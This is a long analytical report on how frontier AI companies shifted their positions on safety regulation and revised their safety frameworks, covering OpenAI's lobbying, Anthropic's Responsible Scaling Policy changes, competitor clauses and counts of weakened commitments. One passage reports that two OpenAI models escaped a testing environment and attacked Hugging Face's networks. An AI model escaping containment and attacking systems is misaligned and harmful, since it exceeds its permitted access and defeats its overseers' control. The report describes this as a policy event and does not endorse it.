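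An auditor might find that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak. A verifier would have to assess whether the framework was good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day for each violation.

Under the bill, developers would not need the government's approval to release a model. Large developers would have to register and pay a fee, but only the verifiers would need a license. The government could suspend a model by emergency order if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI's support for the bill's assessments was therefore consistent with what Altman had said in 2025 about prior approval, and was not a return to his 2023 proposal.

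The bill would impose its strictest duties on the companies that lead the market. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was $16.3 billion, more than three times the revenue threshold for those duties. A startup that had spent $10 billion but earned little would not need a verifier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, considers this a loophole. He also objects that the government could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so a developer that found a more efficient way to train a dangerous model might escape the law.

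The bill would also benefit developers by barring states from imposing new duties on them concerning disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The bill does not define "new", so its effect on existing state laws is somewhat unclear.

The emergency order would also become the executive branch's only way to restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers had a recent reason to want this limit on executive power. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department had used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release.

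Preemption was the most disputed part of the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes the June draft as a compromise that combined mandatory audits with a three-year freeze on state laws. According to King, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption provision, and the sponsors then narrowed the provision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. OpenAI had included whistleblower protection in its list of federal requirements in July.

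OpenAI's view of preemption changed less than its view of regulation. It wanted a single national standard in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it offered voluntary cooperation in return, and in 2026 it accepted compulsory audits.

### Why OpenAI moved

Lehane said OpenAI had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The timing of the September endorsements fits this explanation, since they came as OpenAI introduced its Astra model and published evidence that AI was speeding up its own research.

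But the explanation leaves out an embarrassing event in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days after OpenAI disclosed the escape, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the government order emergency shutdowns (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to add rules on containing models. OpenAI may have sincerely learned from the escape, or it may have concluded that stricter rules were coming and that it should help write them.

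OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and published its federal blueprint by early June, before the July escape and the September capabilities, so neither can explain those decisions. At that point California and New York already had safety laws, so a federal law copying them would have cost OpenAI little extra and could have stopped other states from going further. This motive accounts well for what OpenAI did in June and July, but poorly for September, when it endorsed state bills that went beyond the common standard and said that harmonizing the rules should not mean freezing them.

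The September endorsements were a smaller concession than they might seem, because the legislature had already passed all four California bills. The endorsements still mattered, since Newsom could veto the bills, as he had vetoed SB 1047.

On September 9, OpenAI privately emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass AI safety legislation, according to a Punchbowl News report cited by IAPP. That matches its public position, unlike its European lobbying in 2022. However, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped found a super PAC (a political committee with no limit on its election spending) that opposes compulsory safety testing before release. Lehane says OpenAI does not fund it.

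### Anthropic

Anthropic's record, the better test of the critics' claim about dominance, mostly runs against it.

In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted developers to be held liable after a catastrophe, based partly on the quality of their safety plans, rather than punished before any harm had occurred. It also opposed creating a new state agency to supervise frontier models. Wiener accepted several of these changes. On August 21, the same day OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

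Anthropic changed its position because the bill changed, so its objection was to the bill's details. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic's amendments weakened the bill. They removed the state's power to act before a disaster, so the state would have had to rely more on the threat of lawsuits afterward.

In June 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years, calling it too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. OpenAI had asked the federal government to override state AI laws three months earlier, so the two companies disagreed on whether it should do so before it had any rules of its own.

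That June, Amodei said that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws, but he objected to removing them without a replacement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, while saying that it would still prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state ones. This preference was a smaller departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state laws than the Future of Life Institute suggests.

SB 53 was also easy for Anthropic to support. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a requirement to publish one would have cost it less than it would have cost a large rival without one. This is a mild version of raising rivals' costs, although the law's main duties did not apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

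Anthropic was more hesitant about New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on safety plans and incident reports. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December.

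In 2026 Anthropic endorsed SB 315, whose mandatory audits went beyond SB 53's requirements, and gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation. In September Amodei called for outside evaluators to have access to AI companies similar to what employees have. Anthropic therefore supported stricter rules as it grew. But it took the lead in revenue only in 2026, so there has been little time for dominance to change its positions.

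### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have mostly opposed binding rules from the start. In 2022 and 2023 both resisted strict duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, and Meta also sought exemptions for open models. Both opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In 2025 Google warned the White House that state rules could hinder innovation, while Meta explicitly asked for federal preemption of those rules.

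The two companies often acted through trade associations. A group representing Google opposed SB 53, and groups with ties to both companies opposed the RAISE Act. In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both belong, opposed SB 315. A trade association's position is weaker evidence of a company's view than the company's own letter, since a member may disagree with the association. But neither company publicly supported SB 315, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic did.

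Google's case also shows why a company's public statements may mislead. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, said in 2025 that AI "can and should be regulated". That year, a group representing Google opposed SB 53 in California. Legg may be sincere, but his view did not determine how Google's representatives lobbied.

Microsoft is harder to classify. It supported federal licensing in 2023. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban on state laws. The two positions are compatible, since a company can want federal licensing and no state rules. But Congress was not expected to pass a licensing law, so supporting the ban meant accepting a long period with neither federal licensing nor state rules.

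xAI has taken few positions. Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in August 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, but the Future of Life Institute lists no stance by the company on SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or preemption.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licenses for powerful models (May 2023) | Prior approval would be "disastrous" (May 2025) | Near-opposite positions, but OpenAI already led the market in 2023 |
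| OpenAI | People should be able to sue AI companies (May 2023) | Supports limits on liability for catastrophes (April 2026) | Partial change |
| OpenAI | Opposes SB 1047 (August 2024) and seeks preemption with voluntary cooperation (March 2025) | Supports SB 315 and federal audits (2026) | Change toward regulation |
| Anthropic | Wants SB 1047 amended (July 2024) | Cautiously favors the amended bill (August 2024) | Objection to details |
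| Anthropic | Opposes a ban on state laws (June 2025) | Supports SB 53 (2025) and SB 315 (2026), but prefers a federal law | No reversal |
| Google | Resists strict duties in the EU's AI Act (2022–23) | Opposes SB 1047 (2024); trade groups oppose later state bills | Consistent opposition |
| Microsoft | Supports federal licensing (2023) | Lobbyists reportedly seek a ban on state laws (2025) | No opposite position on a comparable rule |
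| Meta | Resists strict duties in the EU's AI Act (2022–23) | Opposes SB 1047 (2024) and seeks preemption (2025) | Consistent opposition |
| xAI | Musk supports SB 1047 (2024) | No stance on later state bills | No reversal |

None of the companies meets all the conditions for a strict reversal. OpenAI comes closest, and its case is still serious because it asked for strong rules when they were hypothetical, then opposed milder ones once legislators had written them. The explanation that it did so because it had become dominant fails.

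### The calls for a slowdown

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier model development. Anthropic did so around the time of the paper *When AI builds itself*, which Stan lists among the two companies' warnings that month. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause.

Every company that proposed a pause attached conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on the same terms, and be able to check on each other. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

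Such conditions are sensible because a developer that stops alone may let less careful rivals overtake it. But they let a company endorse a pause knowing that it probably won't have to stop soon, since its main competitors and China are unlikely to agree. A simultaneous pause could also preserve the leading companies' advantage, as could the limit on capability growth that Altman and his colleagues suggested in 2023.

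The June statements are therefore weak evidence against the critics. They could equally be a repeat of the pattern's first stage, in which companies ask for restraint in terms too general to bind them. OpenAI's support in September for compulsory audits is better evidence, because it concerned a written bill whose strictest duties would apply to OpenAI itself.

The order of events also doesn't fit well with the critics' claim that companies request regulation and then oppose it. OpenAI asked for regulation in 2023, resisted it in 2024 and 2025, and asked for it again in 2026, when it was larger than ever but Anthropic was overtaking it in revenue. This could be the start of a second cycle, in which case OpenAI should turn against the FRONTIER Act, or try to weaken its audits, if the bill comes close to passing. As of mid-September, this prediction could not yet be tested, because none of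 the AI bills that House committees had approved had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### A standards body run by the industry

Hassabis proposed a different arrangement in July 2026, a US-led standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The brokers fund it, most of those who deal with the public must belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it.

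*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, which were under way before a new public debate about AI safety broke out in September. That month, Musk called on American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release.

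Altman had proposed an international version shortly before Hassabis's essay. His US-led forum would set standards and make AI technology available to countries and companies that followed them. It could reward safe conduct, but it could also make access to the leading American models depend on accepting rules that the models' developers had helped write.

OpenAI said that industry standards should complement compulsory federal rules, not replace them, and its support for the FRONTIER Act's assessments is consistent with that. Companies sometimes offer self-regulation to avoid stricter rules. Google's record gives more reason for doubt, because it had opposed several binding laws before its AI chief proposed a body that the industry would help run.

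The proposals also raise Stigler's concern about control over entry. If a few leading developers set the tests that every new model must pass, they could make the tests slow or expensive for a challenger, or design them around their own methods. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Musk's scheme would instead give each company a say over its competitors' products.

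FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. A voluntary AI body would have no such legal power, so it could do little to keep out a rival or to stop a member from releasing a dangerous model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior by themselves, and that developers must also have a duty to fix the problems the testers find.

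## How safety commitments were rewritten or dropped

A company can weaken a safeguard by editing its own safety framework, even where a law such as California's SB 53 requires it to have one. Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind on February 24, 2026, when it removed its promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not ready.

### How a conditional commitment works

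Most safety frameworks consist of if-then promises. A *capability threshold* is a dangerous ability that a model might develop. A *required safeguard* is a protection that the company must have before it trains or releases a model with that ability. A *pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or release if the safeguard is missing, until it is ready.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a typical commitment. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic had to apply a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model and protect it from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an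 acceptable level by other means until it could.

This format lets a company promise caution about dangers that do not exist yet, without predicting when they will arise. But the company that would have to stop is normally the one that judges whether its model has crossed the threshold.

### Breach, revision and correction

A company *breaches* a commitment if it acts against a promise that is still in force. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI did not give its safety team the computing power it had promised in 2023. If they are right, OpenAI breached its commitment. A company *revises* a commitment if it changes what it has promised. It *corrects* a commitment if it rewords a promise that failed to express what it meant, without changing the substance.

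In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, a trivial breach of its three-month deadline. It then revised the policy to extend the interval to six months, to avoid rushed tests. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of how well models work on their own. The old text could be read as requiring a formal policy change for this, so Anthropic corrected the wording to make it clearer.

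Companies have a reason to present revisions as corrections. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the company had to do less afterward. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons was large numbers of people getting past the model's filters, not theft by a few employees. That may be right, but the change was a revision because it reduced what Anthropic had to do.

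A company that can revise its safety framework whenever it likes can always avoid breaching it by changing it first. Anthropic's board, for example, can approve a new version after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. A company's compliance with its own framework is therefore weak evidence that the framework restrains it.

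### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It expected the requirements for the next safety level to be "difficult, binding constraints".

To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic also measured the danger of its models against a world without other companies' language models, so a catastrophic risk from rivals' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

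The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Williams and Freund explain this exception in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment written for GovAI, which researches AI governance.

In October 2024, version 2.0 made this exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. A provision like this, which lets a company relax its safeguards or drop a pause because of what rivals do, is called a *competitor clause*. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote. The summary at the front of version 2.2 still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so anyone who read only the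 summary would have thought the promise was unconditional.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap between the two depends on the danger:

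- For a model that could help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises on its own to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It expects these to meet its recommendation to the industry.
- For a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, Anthropic promises to keep and analyze records of all its critical development work, to test its models' behavior systematically and to pursue ambitious research on security. Its recommendation to the industry is much stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could steal or use the model to cause a catastrophe.

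Version 2.2 made security against theft by state-level attackers a minimum requirement for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, but version 3.0 only recommends it. This weakens the commitment, although Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had in place. Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

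The rewrite also removed the threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that such judgments were becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

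Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach this higher threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
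- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, so the policy does not require a pause there, although that is probably when pausing would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, a term the policy does not define.

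Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on December 2. Since April, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other situations too. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is fair, because a company is always free to pause and a promise to consider it creates no duty.

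Some other changes strengthened oversight, and others weakened it. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to a minimum of 200.

### Disclosure in place of a pause

To make up for the weaker commitments, version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish more. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out dated goals, which are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic reports whether it meets them. In February, for example, it set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters by January 1, 2027. The method had to find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic finished in October 2026,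 according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that readers could not judge its conclusions.

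Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave this system its first serious test. The difficult question was whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years of progress at the normal pace in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training 9 times more effective each year, doubling the pace would require a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9) in one year. AI must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

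Anthropic concluded in August that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and advised Anthropic on the original policy, then examined a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

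The review went beyond what the policy required, since Anthropic had not declared any model highly capable. It found that the judgment was much closer than Anthropic's report suggested, but the public could not check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers.

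METR published its review on November 5. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had now met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause, because the duty to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or that its competitors all have strong safeguards. OpenAI has also reported that AI is speeding up its research. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required security against state-level attackers. The comparison is inexact, because the old threshold applied to a single model, and Anthropic does not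 believe its newest one, Claude Mythos 5.2, has reached the threshold by itself. But the rewrite removed a strict requirement that Anthropic might have faced within about a year.

Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. Anthropic thus held back its models voluntarily nine months after dropping its promise to pause. This counts in favor of its sincerity, but it is not a commitment, since Anthropic can resume whenever it chooses.

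### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that no company can make AI safe alone. If careful developers stopped while others continued, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) also gave three practical reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. And a company might not be able to meet the highest safety levels without help. The think tank RAND, for instance, considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this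 would defeat the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. He said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. Part of the case for this change is that a company has a strong reason to decide it has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would trigger a pause or a very burdensome safeguard.

Later events fit this argument. In February, when crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, the company struggled to decide whether it had crossed one. By November, declaring a threshold crossed no longer carried that risk, and Anthropic did so without relying on what it had observed in current models. But critics can read the same events as evidence that the new threshold is easy to declare crossed because so little is required of the company afterward.

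Other people objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. Some said that its staff had told them the promise to pause was binding. Private conversations are hard to check, but the public record partly supports the complaint. The 2023 policy used the phrase "binding constraints", and that October Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and did not correct it. But some outside observers had doubted for years that the company would pause.

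Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and keeping it would have credibly warned governments. Reporting that the risks are too high and then releasing the model anyway would do neither. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure.

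They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it but used the competitor clause to get out of it, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because they thought it was the most honest.

There were other options, as some of their own suggestions show. Anthropic could have promised minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. It could also have promised a short pause of fixed length, much like the delay it chose in November. A few weeks' delay would not have let a careless rival take over the field.

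A deeper problem with the collective argument is that every developer can use it. Each can believe that it is more careful than its rivals and that its own pause would therefore make the world less safe. If they all reason this way, none will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to help, but it takes effect only after those competitors have shown that they are careful. Regulation is the obvious remaining solution. In March, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was not pressing for it as hard as its own argument implied it should. Anthropic has since endorsed Illinois's compulsory audits, and Amodei proposed legal limits on the pace of AI development in his November essay.

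### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. For "Critical" capability it requires them during development as well. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

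- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces publicly that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Google DeepMind's clause is shorter and vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company said that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole industry adopts them. It described these as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. Anthropic made much the same distinction a year later. Google DeepMind did not specify how many rivals would have to fall short, or promise to announce a change.

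Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, has no comparable clause about rivals, but its definition of risk may have a similar effect. Meta promises to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. It also promises not to release a model that gives significant help toward such a scenario but does not fully enable it. Once a rival's model can enable the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model no longer does so uniquely.

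### What happens if a rival releases an unprotected model

Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a person with a basic science degree through making a known biological weapon, with no filters to prevent it. The other companies each have a model with the same ability, still behind safeguards. Their frameworks would lead to different results.

| Framework | Could the company relax its safeguards? | Main conditions |
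|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | No | Exception only for an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Yes | The rival lacks equivalent protections; Anthropic urges the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No | Must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Yes | Confirms the facts, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival |
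| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Apparently | None stated |
| Meta (February 2025) | Possibly | Would have to argue that its model no longer "uniquely" enables an attack |

Anthropic's latest policy is stricter on this danger than the version it replaced, which critics of version 3.0 tend to overlook. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would mean little here, because the rival has no protection and almost any filter would be better. The main restraint is the requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully, but if dangerous instructions are already available to everyone, OpenAI could argue that one more source adds little. OpenAI would have to announce the change, so outsiders could at least dispute that argument.

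The result for Anthropic changes if the rival's model can instead double the pace of AI research. Version 2.2 required strong security for such a model, although its competitor clause might have let Anthropic lower the requirement. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could continue without a pause, provided it carried out its own plans for monitoring, testing and disclosure, because it would no longer be alone in the lead and would have no evidence that all its competitors are careful.

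### Bans on military use

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all loosened their limits on military use. They did so by revising usage policies and statements of principle, not safety frameworks, and none of the changes depended on a capability threshold. Whether the changes made the world less safe is debatable, since many people believe that democratic governments should have access to the best AI.

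Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. The new text dropped the ban on military use and told customers not to use the service to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. An army could now use OpenAI's models for paperwork or cybersecurity, for example. OpenAI said it wanted simple, easily applied principles, and mentioned its cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. That December, it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defenses against drones.

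Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. It promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. It said at the time that it would still work with armed forces in areas such as training and cybersecurity. In February 2025 it deleted the whole list of applications it would not pursue. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but do not rule out weapons. Explaining the change, Hassabis and a Google colleague, James Manyika, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

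Meta still prohibits military use, warfare and espionage in the license terms for its Llama models, but it has made exceptions. In November 2024 it announced that US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use the models. It later extended the permission to several allied countries. A few days before the November announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorized, but it had little power to stop the researchers because it had already published the model.

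Anthropic's usage policy prohibited activities such as designing or using weapons, but the company never had a general ban on military customers. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, for example to warn of possible military action. The bans on weapons, disinformation and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. By February 2026 the US military was also using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. In its dispute with the Pentagon that month, Anthropic defended only two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

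## Measuring how often commitments are weakened or unmet

A few well-known cases cannot show how often companies weaken their safety commitments, so researchers have compared many companies. Some counted the changes between versions of a company's safety framework. Others graded the strength of the frameworks or checked whether companies had kept their promises. The same company can do well on one measure and poorly on another, since it may have weakened its framework and still have the strongest one in the industry.

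Most of the frameworks came out after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish them. Four more made the same promise later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

### Counting changes between versions

The most detailed count is in *Silent Revision* (2026) by Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their changes. Seven of the companies had issued more than one version.

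Zhu counted individual commitments, meaning any statement, firm or weak, in which a company commits itself to a practice. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment in the older version, or moved it to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu also counted the new commitments in each newer version.

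A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what must happen after a given result. For example, Microsoft once promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but its 2026 version says every twelve, which is a material weakening. Rewording a commitment without changing its force did not count. If a change made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted the change as a weakening.

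Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. Leaving out the 54 changes that went in both directions reduces the share to 70%.

Companies weakened, removed or moved about 43% of the 536 commitments in the older versions of their frameworks, and left about as many unchanged. This total counts a commitment again each time its company revised the framework. The three-quarters figure is higher because it is a share of the 306 changes, which do not include commitments that stayed the same.

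The 306 changes also exclude 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Counting them this way would favor the companies, because a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a weakened promise to stop training.

| Revision | Commitments in older version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
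|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (April 2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
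| Naver (July 2026) | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, between two drafts (February 2025) | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI (August 2025) | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI (December 2025) | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| xAI (June 2026) | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's version 3.0 were the most one-sided of the large revisions. Anthropic kept only nine of the 69 commitments in its version 2.2 without a material change. OpenAI strengthened two commitments and weakened, removed or moved 30. For example, OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but the newer version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion.

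Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made several commitments vaguer. Version 2.0 had set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI development, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who decides.

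Three revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened: Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's December 2025 revision. Google DeepMind went from weakening its commitments on balance to strengthening them within seven months, so weakening, though common, is not inevitable.

A count can also miss how much each change matters. Meta's revision added 57 commitments, far more than any other company's, but it also changed the consequence of finding that a model poses a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta still has to reduce the risk to a moderate level before release. Zhu's count gives this change the same weight as any of the 57 additions, although it may matter more than most of them.

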